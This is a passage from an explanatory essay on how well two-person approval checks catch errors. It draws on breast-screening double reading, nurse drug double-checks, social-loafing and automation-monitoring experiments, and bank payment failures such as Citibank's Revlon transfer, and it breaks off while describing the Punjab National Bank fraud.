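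This seems right if he has really looked and she is as reliable as he assumes, because his approval is then the best decision on the evidence they have between them. But his approval no longer reflects what he found, so a manager who sees two names in the log would naturally assume that two people had found nothing wrong, when one of them had found a reason to refuse. He also rarely knows how reliable she is. If she approved without reading the request, her approval is not evidence, and by deferring to it he discards the only evidence anyone has gathered. And if he is going to defer to her in most cases anyway, he has little reason to spend 15 minutes finding out what the database holds.

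Hiding the first approver's tick would do little for the retailer currently, because the second approver receives a request only after she has approved it, so he can work out what she decided. To keep him from knowing, the company would have to send him requests whether or not she approved them. Breast screening programmes already do something like this, so they are a good place to look for the effect of seeing the first person's answer.

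### Two readers for each mammogram

Many European screening programmes have two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide separately whether to recall her for further tests. A recall is like an approver's refusal, since it flags a possible problem, and a decision not to recall is like an approval.

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied 1,119,191 women who attended 43 centres in England between December 2012 and November 2014. The screening software can mask the first reader's opinion, showing only the word "Entered". The second reader's view was masked in this way for 34% of the women; for the rest, the second reader could see the first decision. If the two readers disagreed, the case went to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decided it.

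When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they were blinded to that decision and 33.0% of the time if they could see it. In a statistical model that allowed for age and for differences between readers and centres, the estimated chance that the second reader would also recall a woman at her first screening was 69.8% with blinding and 74.7% without. Among women the first reader had not recalled, second readers recalled about 2.3% whether or not they could see the first decision.

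When a second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, she can miss a third opinion that might have spared her further tests. Disagreements go to arbitration, but most centres recall a woman without arbitration if both readers recall her. If second readers who could see the first reader's recall had disagreed with it as often as blinded ones did, about 2,200 more women would have gone to arbitration. A company that sends split verdicts to a manager would have the same problem with copied approvals, because the manager would never see the cases where the second approver had doubts but went along.

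Women were recalled slightly less often after arbitration when the second reader was blinded. The study's abstract gives the odds of recall with blinding as 0.923 times the odds without it (95% credible interval 0.864 to 0.986). That figure is for a 60-year-old woman at her first screening. For a woman of average age who had attended before, as nearly four in five had, the ratio was 0.869. Of the women recalled after a blinded second reading, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% of those recalled after an unblinded one. Cancer detection showed no clear change, at 0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86% without.

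It's doubtful how much of this difference was caused by blinding. Most centres blinded either nearly all their second readings or almost none, so the comparison is largely between different centres. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reading was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), even though they had no earlier decision to copy. That gap is more than half the size of the one among second readers. But Cooper and colleagues got a similar result from the six centres that used both methods. The conformity finding looks more reliable than the findings on outcomes, because a general difference between centres would not obviously appear only when the first reader had recalled someone.

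A four-eyes rule is closer to the Dutch screening programme, where a recall by either reader is enough. Cooper and colleagues summarise a comparison there by Klompenhouwer and colleagues. The programme found 83.1% of cancers when the second reader was blinded and 75.5% when the second reader knew the first reader's opinion. With blinding, it recalled more women (3.3% against 2.9%), and fewer women developed cancer between screenings (1.5 per 1,000 against 2.1). Blinding also led to more false alarms and more biopsies of harmless lumps. The number of cancers found per 1,000 screenings did not differ significantly, so the main evidence for blinding is the reduction in cancers that appeared between screenings.

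Under the Dutch rule, any woman the first reader recalls has further tests, so the second reader can change the outcome only for women the first reader passed. Unless the first readers also behaved differently, the Dutch result suggests that second readers who saw a normal verdict were less willing to contradict it. Such deference is the error that matters most for approvals, but there is no sign of it in the English data. One possible reason is that an English reader who contradicts a normal verdict only sends the case to arbitration, while a Dutch reader who does so recalls the woman on their own judgment. A second approver whose refusal stops an action outright is in the Dutch reader's position.

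Blinding does not make two readers' errors independent. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch screenings, all with blinded second readers. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. Both readers missed a further 168 cancers.

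On these figures, the first readers found 71% of the known cancers, but the second readers found only 33% of those the first had missed. If the second readers would also have found 71% when working alone, the error correlation r was about 0.54, a little above what Swain and Guttmann's handbook calls high dependence. The true value is probably lower, because some of the 168 cancers will have grown after the mammogram, so no reader could have seen them. The two readers were blinded to each other's answers, but they shared a cue, because both could see whether the technician who took the images would have recalled the woman.

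In breast cancer screening in north-east Scotland, the second reader starts without seeing the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms assessed there by pairs drawn from 11 readers. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. Four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test agreed with the same partners to a different extent depending on whether they read first or second, which shouldn't happen if agreement depends only on how similarly two people judge mammograms.

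This looks like sensible deference, from less experienced readers to more experienced ones. De Vries and colleagues found no link between how much a pair agreed and how many cancers it detected, and they suggest that newly qualified readers might learn from seeing a colleague's opinion. But they had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, where the Dutch comparison found a difference. They also couldn't tell when a second reader had looked at the first reader's opinion.

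### Drug checks that were meant to be independent

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before giving it to a patient, at least for riskier drugs. In an independent check, the second nurse works out from the patient's chart what the drug and dose should be, without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says what the second should find, for instance by holding out a syringe and saying "this is the five millilitres for bed six".

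In 2016, researchers watched how nurses double-checked drugs at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital's policy required independent checks for most drugs. It barred nurses from sharing details before or during the check, and came with a flow chart of each nurse's role. Over 22 weeks, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a double check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts.

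| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

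The error rates look alarming partly because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. Where policy required a double check, doses that got one were not measurably safer than doses that didn't. The potential severity of the errors did not differ significantly either. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, and the researchers estimated that the checks cost the hospital about A$2.7 million a year.

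We can learn almost nothing about independent checks from these results. Only 36 of the doses that required an independent check got one, so the researchers had to pool them with the primed checks. Even if all 36 checks had been perfect, they would hardly have changed the average. The study doesn't quite show that primed checks are useless, either. Only 231 doses went without a full check, so the estimate is too uncertain to rule out that double-checking cut the odds of an error by a third or raised them by a fifth.

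When the check was optional, doses that were checked had fewer errors than doses that weren't, although nearly all of these checks were also primed. The most likely explanation is that nurses chose when to ask for a check. They asked more often when they had less than two years' experience, when they weren't multitasking, and after six in the evening. A nurse with time to find a colleague probably also has time to measure a dose carefully, and would make fewer errors even if the colleague caught none. The researchers adjusted for 13 factors, including experience and multitasking, but could not adjust for how careful or unsure a nurse was.

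It's also possible that the optional checks really worked better. A nurse who is unsure of a calculation and asks someone to go through it gives that person something specific to check. The largest difference was in dosing errors, at 17 per 100 doses with an optional check and 29 without. This fits both explanations reasonably well, and only an experiment that assigned the checks at random could distinguish between them.

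The Sydney nurses primed each other because it is the natural and quicker way to ask for help, not because the policy was vague. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip required double checks and how hospitals have tried to improve compliance. The obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. According to the review, studies often measure compliance by whether someone documented a second check, which doesn't show whether the check was independent. Nearly all the Sydney nurses would have counted as compliant by that measure.

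Research on double-checking often confuses primed checks with independent ones. Alsulami's 2012 review found 16 articles, only three of them quantitative. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies and concluded that there was not enough evidence that double-checking led to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. Only three of the 13 distinguished independent checks from other kinds, according to a summary by NursingCenter (2019).

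Studies also differ in what they count as an error. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The Sydney rate was hundreds of times higher. Averaging such figures would make little sense.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which recommends selective double-checking, accepted that good studies were scarce. It still argued, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. That is a fair reading of weak evidence, since most of the disappointing results come from checks that were not independent. But nurses carried out the practice as written in only 1% of cases, so a busy ward may not be able to rely on it.

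### What randomised trials found

Simulations avoid self-selection because researchers can plant errors and decide who double-checks. Douglass and colleagues ran one with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Double-checking improved error detection, according to PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), but the gain depended on the kind of error. It was clear when the nurses had been given the wrong vial. An error in a weight-based dose was caught by 7 of the 21 double-checking pairs and 2 of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks, a difference that could be due to chance.

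A second person has a good chance of noticing a wrong vial by reading the label, but can catch a wrong dose only by redoing the calculation. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. In some pairs, a nurse rightly voiced a concern but dropped it because her partner reassured or hurried her. This could not have happened if each had recorded a verdict before they spoke.

The second person can catch far more errors when told what to check. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a simulation in which second nurses used a checklist to look for drugs meant for a different patient. They caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. The prompt directed the nurses to the identity check without suggesting what they would find, which is the reverse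 of priming.

Talking to a colleague can also help. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a randomised trial in which pairs of emergency doctors cross-checked each other's work. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because there were fewer near misses. The trial compared cross-checking with ordinary practice, so it shows that a second doctor can help, but not whether one who didn't know the first doctor's answer would have helped more.

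*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (March 2026) is the most direct test of independent checks. The researchers put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through simulated drug rounds with planted errors. Each pair did both single checks and independent double checks, in random order. In the double checks, each nurse had to verify the drug, dose and other details separately. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. The double checks took about five minutes longer per set of drugs.

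The gain is real but much smaller than statistical independence would give. Two people who each catch 66.3% of errors would together catch 88.6% if their misses were unrelated. The observed result matches the joint miss formula with an r of about 0.5. These nurses had not told each other what to find, so a visible verdict can't be the main reason for the shortfall. Some planted errors were presumably harder than others for everyone.

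The benefit also went entirely to the more experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks. That drop could easily be chance, but if it is real, correlated errors can't explain it. Two people who always miss the same things would still catch as much together as either does alone. A pair can do worse than that only if at least one of them checks less well with a partner. In the study, the less experienced nurses did catch fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone.

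## Do people check less carefully when someone else is checking too?

The less experienced nurses in that simulation may have caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers because they knew a colleague would check after them. Psychologists call it social loafing when people work less hard on a task because someone else shares responsibility for it. In early experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly in a group than alone.

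Loafing is a different problem from following a colleague's verdict. A second approver who defers may have opened the retailer's database, noticed the tax records and let his colleague's approval outweigh his doubts, while one who loafs never opens the database. Hiding the first verdict prevents deference but not loafing, because people can loaf as long as they know that a colleague is also checking. Loafing also affects a different part of the joint miss formula. It raises p, the share of bad actions that each approver misses, even if r stays at zero. A company that measured its approvers' miss rates when they worked alone would therefore underestimate how many bad actions they would miss as a pair.

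### Why a second checker might look less

Checking less can be reasonable. If the retailer's second approver were the only approver, 1 in 100 of the requests he saw would be bad. Because he sees only those his colleague has approved, about 1 in 470 are bad. He has other work to do, and spending 15 minutes investigating a database is nearly five times less likely to prevent harm than if he were the only approver.

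Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, put this reasoning into a short economic model. Each of n people checks for an error and chooses how carefully to do it, so as to minimise:

π₀ × π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ × B + c(πᵢ)

Here π₀ is the chance that there is an error, π₁ to πₙ are the checkers' miss rates, and B is the penalty each checker suffers if nobody catches the error. The last term is the effort person i needs to keep their miss rate down to πᵢ. Since the miss rates are multiplied together, one person's effort is worth less when errors are rare or colleagues are good at checking. Cheng showed that each person's miss rate rises as the group grows.

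Whether the group as a whole gets worse depends on how quickly checking becomes harder. If each halving of a person's miss rate takes the same effort, adding people doesn't change the group's miss rate. For example, one person working alone might miss 20%, while two people working together would each miss 45%, and both would miss about 20% (45% of 45%). A second checker helps if each further halving takes more effort than the last, and does harm if it takes less. It probably takes more for approvers, because reading a command takes seconds and finding out who uses a database takes much longer. So even selfish approvers should usually do better in pairs, though by less than their solo miss rates suggest. This model assumes that each person expects the full penalty, and two approvers who expect to split the blame would make less effort.

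People may also loaf without deciding to. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that researchers have not settled how conscious loafing is. They have found that people loaf more when nobody can tell who did what, when a partner performs well, and when the partner's work duplicates their own. A four-eyes rule duplicates work by design. But working with others can also increase effort. People often do simple, familiar tasks better in front of others, and some work harder to make up for a weak partner.

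### Two people watching one machine

Pilots and plant operators often supervise automated systems in teams. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether this protects them from automation bias by comparing two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight. A computer aid announced events that needed a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The participants knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right.

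The 48 pairs and 48 individuals, all students, did about equally badly. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives averages of 1.85 missed events out of 6 and 3.25 wrong instructions followed out of 6, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. If two people each missed events at that rate, independently of each other, both would miss the same event only about 0.6 times out of 6. Loafing is one explanation, but Skitka did not measure effort. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which gave them a legitimate reason to watch the gauges less.

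Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, did measure effort. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to supervise an automated controller, whose decisions they could check by clicking to reveal two readings. Half believed they shared this task with the person at the next workstation and were told that only the team's result would count. Partitions separated the two, they could not talk, and neither would learn what the other had found, so neither could defer to the other's verdict.

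Over 144 rounds, people working alone made an average of 112 full checks and people with a partner made 85. On average, at least one member of a pair made a full check in 125 rounds, but the difference between 125 and 112 could easily be chance. Two people checking independently, each as often as the solo participants, would have covered about 137 rounds. If we take the averages at face value, loafing removed about half of the gain that a second person should have brought. The pairs' advantage over people working alone was clearest in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more often as they got used to the task, while people with a partner checked slightly less.

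The controller in that experiment never failed, so the researchers measured how often people checked it, not how many failures they caught. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which the controller did fail. Participants who expected only a team evaluation each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback after the experiment checked about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

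A second check can still help when each person catches 25% fewer failures. If errors are independent, a drop of that size cancels the benefit only when people working alone would catch about 89% of failures or more. The retailer's approvers catch 80% alone. If each caught a quarter fewer, they would catch 60% each and 84% together, which is an improvement, but a poor return on a second salary.

The feedback result is encouraging because merely expecting feedback changed how people worked. Expecting feedback also reduced loafing in an earlier experiment, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel's *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. This effect may be harder to achieve with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making professional pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, and it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked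 the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

Recording both approvers' names in the retailer's log may not make each of them accountable, because the log doesn't show whether the second approver opened the database. Unless a deletion goes wrong, a careless approval looks the same as a careful one.

### Checking after someone else

Most second approvals come after the first, so the second person can learn how good the first one is. Conte and Jacobs (1997) studied this with a routine error-checking task in *Redundant systems influences on performance*. Cymek reports that people who checked after a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, while people who checked after a less reliable one did not reduce their effort.

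A colleague's reputation seems to matter less than the work people see from that colleague. Cymek also describes experiments by Bertović in which participants looked for flaws in ultrasonic images of a copper part. Some second inspectors heard that their colleague was highly experienced, but they found as many flaws as those who had heard nothing. Both groups could see that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws.

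In 2022, Cymek and Manzey tested sequential checks in a simulated chemical plant, again with three tasks to do at once. Neither person loafed when the second could not see the first's quality ratings. But when the second person saw ratings from a partner who was almost always right, they checked much less and missed more defects. They did not put the saved effort into their other tasks, so they weren't just shifting it to where it was more useful. Even so, the pair made more checks and found more defects than one person did.

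Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rotated letter E. Each image stayed blurred except where they moved the mouse, which let Cymek record how long they searched and how much they uncovered. There were 36 targets in 320 images. In one experiment, with 60 people, the second searcher did not see the first searcher's marks. In the other, with 57 people, the second searcher saw marks supposedly made by a partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to show every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the last quarter.

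| | Alone | First of two | Second of two | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Marks visible: targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: false alarms per person or pair | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

When the marks were hidden, there was no sign of loafing, and the pairs were close to independent. Based on the figures in the first row, r is about 0.07, far below the roughly 0.5 for the nurses and the Dutch mammogram readers. This is probably because nobody could misunderstand what an E was. Most misses were probably momentary lapses, which two people seldom have over the same image, whereas the retailer's approvers shared a false belief about the database.

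When the first searcher's marks were visible, second searchers spent significantly less time on each image than first searchers did, but not significantly less than people working alone, so they didn't loaf by the usual definition. Part of the gap seems to have come from first searchers taking longer than people working alone, though that difference just missed statistical significance. They may have taken longer because they knew a colleague would see their marks. Pairs did about equally well in both experiments, so showing the first person's marks didn't clearly hurt performance overall.

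Cymek suggests that second checkers' effort dropped more in 2022 because they were doing other tasks at the same time. If so, the retailer's second approver may also check less carefully, since he is an engineer with his own work to finish.

### Inspecting boards after a robot

The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students inspect images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others saw images on which a robot arm had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the boards, but it missed five defects in the last quarter.

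People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups searched for the same length of time and uncovered the same share of each board. The researchers suggest that those who followed the robot were "looking but not seeing", moving the mouse over the boards just as much but paying less attention to what it revealed. If so, a company could not detect loafing by recording how long an approver keeps a request open.

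The evidence for this is weak, since it rests on five defects per person, and a test that allowed for a difference in either direction would probably not have reached significance. The robot's marks also showed participants what it had concluded, so they may have been trusting it as well as loafing. The second check was still very useful, because people who followed the robot found two-thirds of the defects it had missed. The robot marked about 95% of all the defects, while people working alone found about 80%.

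### Rare mistakes and long shifts

Even people working alone miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Airports counter it by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags, so that screeners occasionally find one. A first check makes the problem worse for the second checker by removing most of the bad cases. If the retailer's first approver missed 5% of bad actions instead of 20%, only about 1 in 1,900 requests reaching her colleague would be bad.

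Because bad actions are rare, it is also hard to tell a good colleague from a poor one. Of the 9,425 actions the first approver lets through in a year, 9,405 are good, so her approvals are right 99.8% of the time. If she approved everything without reading it, they would still be right 99% of the time. In the experiments, second checkers relaxed when they followed a partner who really was almost perfect, but at the retailer even an approver who read nothing would look almost perfect.

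The experiments may understate loafing among approvers. In Cymek's 2024 study, about one image in ten contained a target, nearly fifty times the rate of bad actions that the second approver faces. The sessions lasted an hour or two, and participants knew researchers were recording what they did. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Onnasch said that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Cymek said researchers need to study skilled workers in real workplaces to find out how big the problem is.

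The experiments might also overstate the effect. A student loses nothing by missing an E, while an engineer who approves the deletion of the tax records could lose his job. Some of the strongest results came from people who had been told that only the team's performance would count. Most of the experiments that measured effort came from one group in Berlin and had small samples. The finding that blinded checkers did not loaf is based on about 20 people in each condition, so it rules out only a large effect. Field evidence is also weak, and Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that dangerous industries have confidence in two-person checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

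### Can a second check make things worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his three reasons. An extra component can make all the others fail, as when an aircraft engine catches fire. People who know they have a backup may do less, which Sagan called "social shirking". People who feel safer may take bigger risks.

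Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If each new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level, the chance of success no longer collapses as guards are added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if they succeed or fail independently.

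| Guards | Sagan: lose 15 points each time | Bunn: lose 15% each time | Bunn: lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on how much guards shirk. He also thought that extra guards could make each one more effective, since a guard who expects to lose a fight may run away. The second row is the relevant one for a four-eyes rule, and it shows two people doing better than one even under Sagan's assumption. Sagan's argument is a much stronger objection to adding a fifth approver than to adding a second.

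Pairs found more than a person working alone did in Cymek and Manzey's sequential checks and in both of Cymek's visual searches. They did not in Skitka's flights or in the plant simulations without individual feedback, where both people were watching the same system at once. These results fit the arithmetic of combining two checks. If only the second approver checks less carefully, the pair still catches everything the first would have caught alone, and can catch more. If both check less carefully, the pair may do no better than one person working alone. For approvers who would each miss 20% alone, this happens when each misses 45%, assuming their misses are independent.

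Correlated errors make it much easier for the second check to become worthless. At r = 0.5, this happens once each approver misses 31%. Sagan's two guards are 84% effective as a pair if they shirk but their errors are uncorrelated, or if they don't shirk but their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With both shirking and correlation, they are 72% effective, which is worse than one guard. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating a guard force. Failures with a common cause, such as an infiltrator, made additional guards counterproductive, while shirking wasted effort and made the common failures more damaging.

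After a failure, it can be difficult to tell whether reviewers checked less carefully because others were checking too, or whether the same information misled them all. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Don Norman suspects that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers. But careful reviewers could also have missed it if they had all relied on the same misleading drawing.

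Sagan's last reason is that people who feel safer take bigger risks, which can happen even when everyone checks carefully. He thought it explained the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made its booster rockets had supported a delay because the cold might stop a rubber seal from working. They changed their minds when an official reminded them that there was a second seal, which the cold then disabled as well. A retailer with two approvers might let its agent attempt riskier jobs. If the number of bad proposals doubled from 100 to 200 a year, two fully attentive approvers with r = 0.5 would let 24 through, compared with the 20 a single approver let through before.

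## What have two-person checks in banks caught and missed?

Bank staff check payments as part of their job, with real money at stake, unlike the students in the loafing experiments. When one of their checks fails badly enough, a court or regulator sometimes establishes what each person saw and believed. Those findings make banks useful for studying how two people come to approve the same mistake.

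### How a bank checks a payment

Suppose a company asks its bank to pay a supplier $28,000. One employee, the maker, logs in and types the amount, the date and the supplier's account number. The software holds the payment until a second employee, the checker, logs in under a different name and verifies the entry against the company's instruction. Large payments may also need a third person, since the number and seniority of the people in the chain rise with the amount, according to Deccan Herald. The bank then releases the payment and records it in its own ledger. To release it, the bank often sends a message over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions.

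The checker usually sees the maker's figures already filled in, so verification is close to a primed check. Some systems instead make the checker retype the amount from the original instruction, and the software compares the two entries. This blinded check catches a typing error by the maker even if the checker is barely paying attention. It can't catch a mistake in the instruction itself or a false belief about what the software will do with the payment.

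Reconciliation happens after the transaction, when someone compares two records that should agree, such as the SWIFT messages a bank has sent and the entries in its ledger, or the money that entered an account and the money that left it. In Indian banks, according to Firstpost's *Punjab National Bank fraud case*, SWIFT produces a daily report of all messages, and staff check the financial ones against the ledger. If $28,000 left the bank and the ledger shows $2,800, the comparison shows the difference even if no one was suspicious.

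The person reconciling doesn't have to judge whether a payment was sensible, so they can find a mistake they would have approved themselves. But they find it only after the money has moved, and only if it makes two records disagree. If the maker picks the wrong supplier, and both the payment and the ledger show that supplier's name, reconciling them won't reveal the mistake.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

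In August 2020 Citibank was collecting loan payments from Revlon, a cosmetics company, and passing them on to the lenders. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, which wasn't due until 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer*.

Five lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in another, and all the lenders were to receive the interest owed up to that day. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it. Flexcube would then calculate each lender's interest, and staff would direct the principal (the sum originally lent) to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money in the bank. Because most payments in Flexcube go to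 outsiders, the software sent all the money out by default unless the user overrode that setting.

Citibank required a maker to enter the payment, a checker to verify it and a final approver to review the work of both. Under the bank's manual, staff had to set three fields to the wash account to keep the principal inside the bank. The maker set only the field for principal. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case, found that all three believed this was enough.

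In his email asking for final approval, the checker wrote that the principal was going to the wash account, and the final approver repeated this in his reply. Both men were describing what they intended and what they took the screen to show. Before releasing the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount or distinguish interest from principal. Since $7.8 million was supposed to leave, the same warning would presumably have appeared if the maker had set all three fields, so it gave them no reason to stop. A warning that $900 million was about to leave would have been much harder to dismiss.

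The final approver shared the maker and checker's belief about Flexcube and received their description of the payment, although he was otherwise well separated from them. The maker and the checker worked in India for Wipro, an outsourcing company, while he was a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware. He had a different employer, a higher rank and no obvious reason to defer to a contractor's staff, so he would have looked independent on an organisation chart.

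Hiding the earlier verdicts from him would probably not have helped, because he already believed that one field was enough. More effort might not have helped either, since an hour spent checking the principal field would only have confirmed that it was set correctly. He needed to doubt his own knowledge of the software and open the manual, which people rarely do for a procedure they think they know.

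This is an extreme case of the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. If 90% of the qualified staff at Citibank would have missed the two unset fields, three employees chosen at random from that staff and checking without conferring would all miss the error 73% of the time. Adding a fourth would reduce this only to 66%.

The checker himself found the error the next morning, when he compared debits with credits. Revlon had supplied only the interest, and the principal had come out of Citibank's own money, so far more had gone out than had come in. He could see this without knowing that he had misunderstood Flexcube. He was as trusting as the day before and no more careful, but he now had a new source of evidence. The third person involved in the payment had reviewed only the old evidence and missed the error.

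Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it, so he would have found no discrepancy by checking the payments against the lenders' balances. The judge gave this match as one reason the lenders could reasonably have taken the money for a deliberate repayment. He could have found the problem only by comparing the payments with what Revlon had paid in or what it had asked for.

By then the money had gone. According to the law firm Choate, some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, but others refused to return more than $500 million, and Citibank did not win on appeal until September 2022, two years after the payment. If Flexcube had shown the money received from Revlon beside the money about to leave before anyone approved the payment, the same comparison would have cost the bank almost nothing.

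### An $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times revealed the error, and Reuters relayed its report in *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). A payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after processing. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

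Two people missing this error is more surprising than three people missing the one in the Revlon payment. Nobody needed to understand the software to see that $81 trillion was wrong, because it is roughly three-quarters of the world's annual economic output. The Financial Times reported that the staff were using a rarely used screen whose amount field was pre-filled with zeros that the user had to delete. That could explain the first person's mistake, but it's a poor explanation for the second person's, because anyone who read the amount with even slight attention would have refused it. Low effort therefore seems a more likely cause here than in the Revlon case, though haste or a badly laid-out screen could have had the same effect. If the bank had required the second official to retype the amount from the customer's instruction, the two entries would not have matched.

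*Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) describes an error that two employees missed before a third caught it. Fortune (2025) reports that the third employee detected a problem with the bank's account balances, so this check was different from the first two. A third official looking at the same payment screen might have approved the payment too. The third employee may simply have been more attentive than the others, but noticing $81 trillion in the balances would have taken little attention.

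According to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, Citigroup called the mistake an inputting error and said the sum was so large that the payment would not have gone through anyway. This is plausible, since a bank can easily program a limit that no genuine payment would exceed. A smaller mistake would therefore have been more dangerous. A credit of $28,000 instead of $280 would pass any such limit and would hardly stand out in a large bank's balances, so catching it would depend much more on the checker.

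### Two passwords at Punjab National Bank

In both Citi cases the people were honest, and it was safe to assume that different log-ins meant different people. That assumption apparently failed at Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large bank majority-owned by the Indian government. In early 2018 PNB reported that staff at one of its Mumbai branches had issued fraudulent guarantees for companies linked to Nirav Modi, a celebrity jeweller.

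The guarantees were letters of undertaking, in which PNB promised to repay an overseas bank's loan to a customer if the customer did not. Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai's *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025) reports that India's Central Bureau of Investigation counted 1,214 fraudulent letters between 2011 and 2017, worth about $3.73 billion. The companies allegedly used loans backed by new letters to repay loans backed by earlier ones. When PNB stopped issuing the letters, 150 were outstanding, worth about $1 billion.

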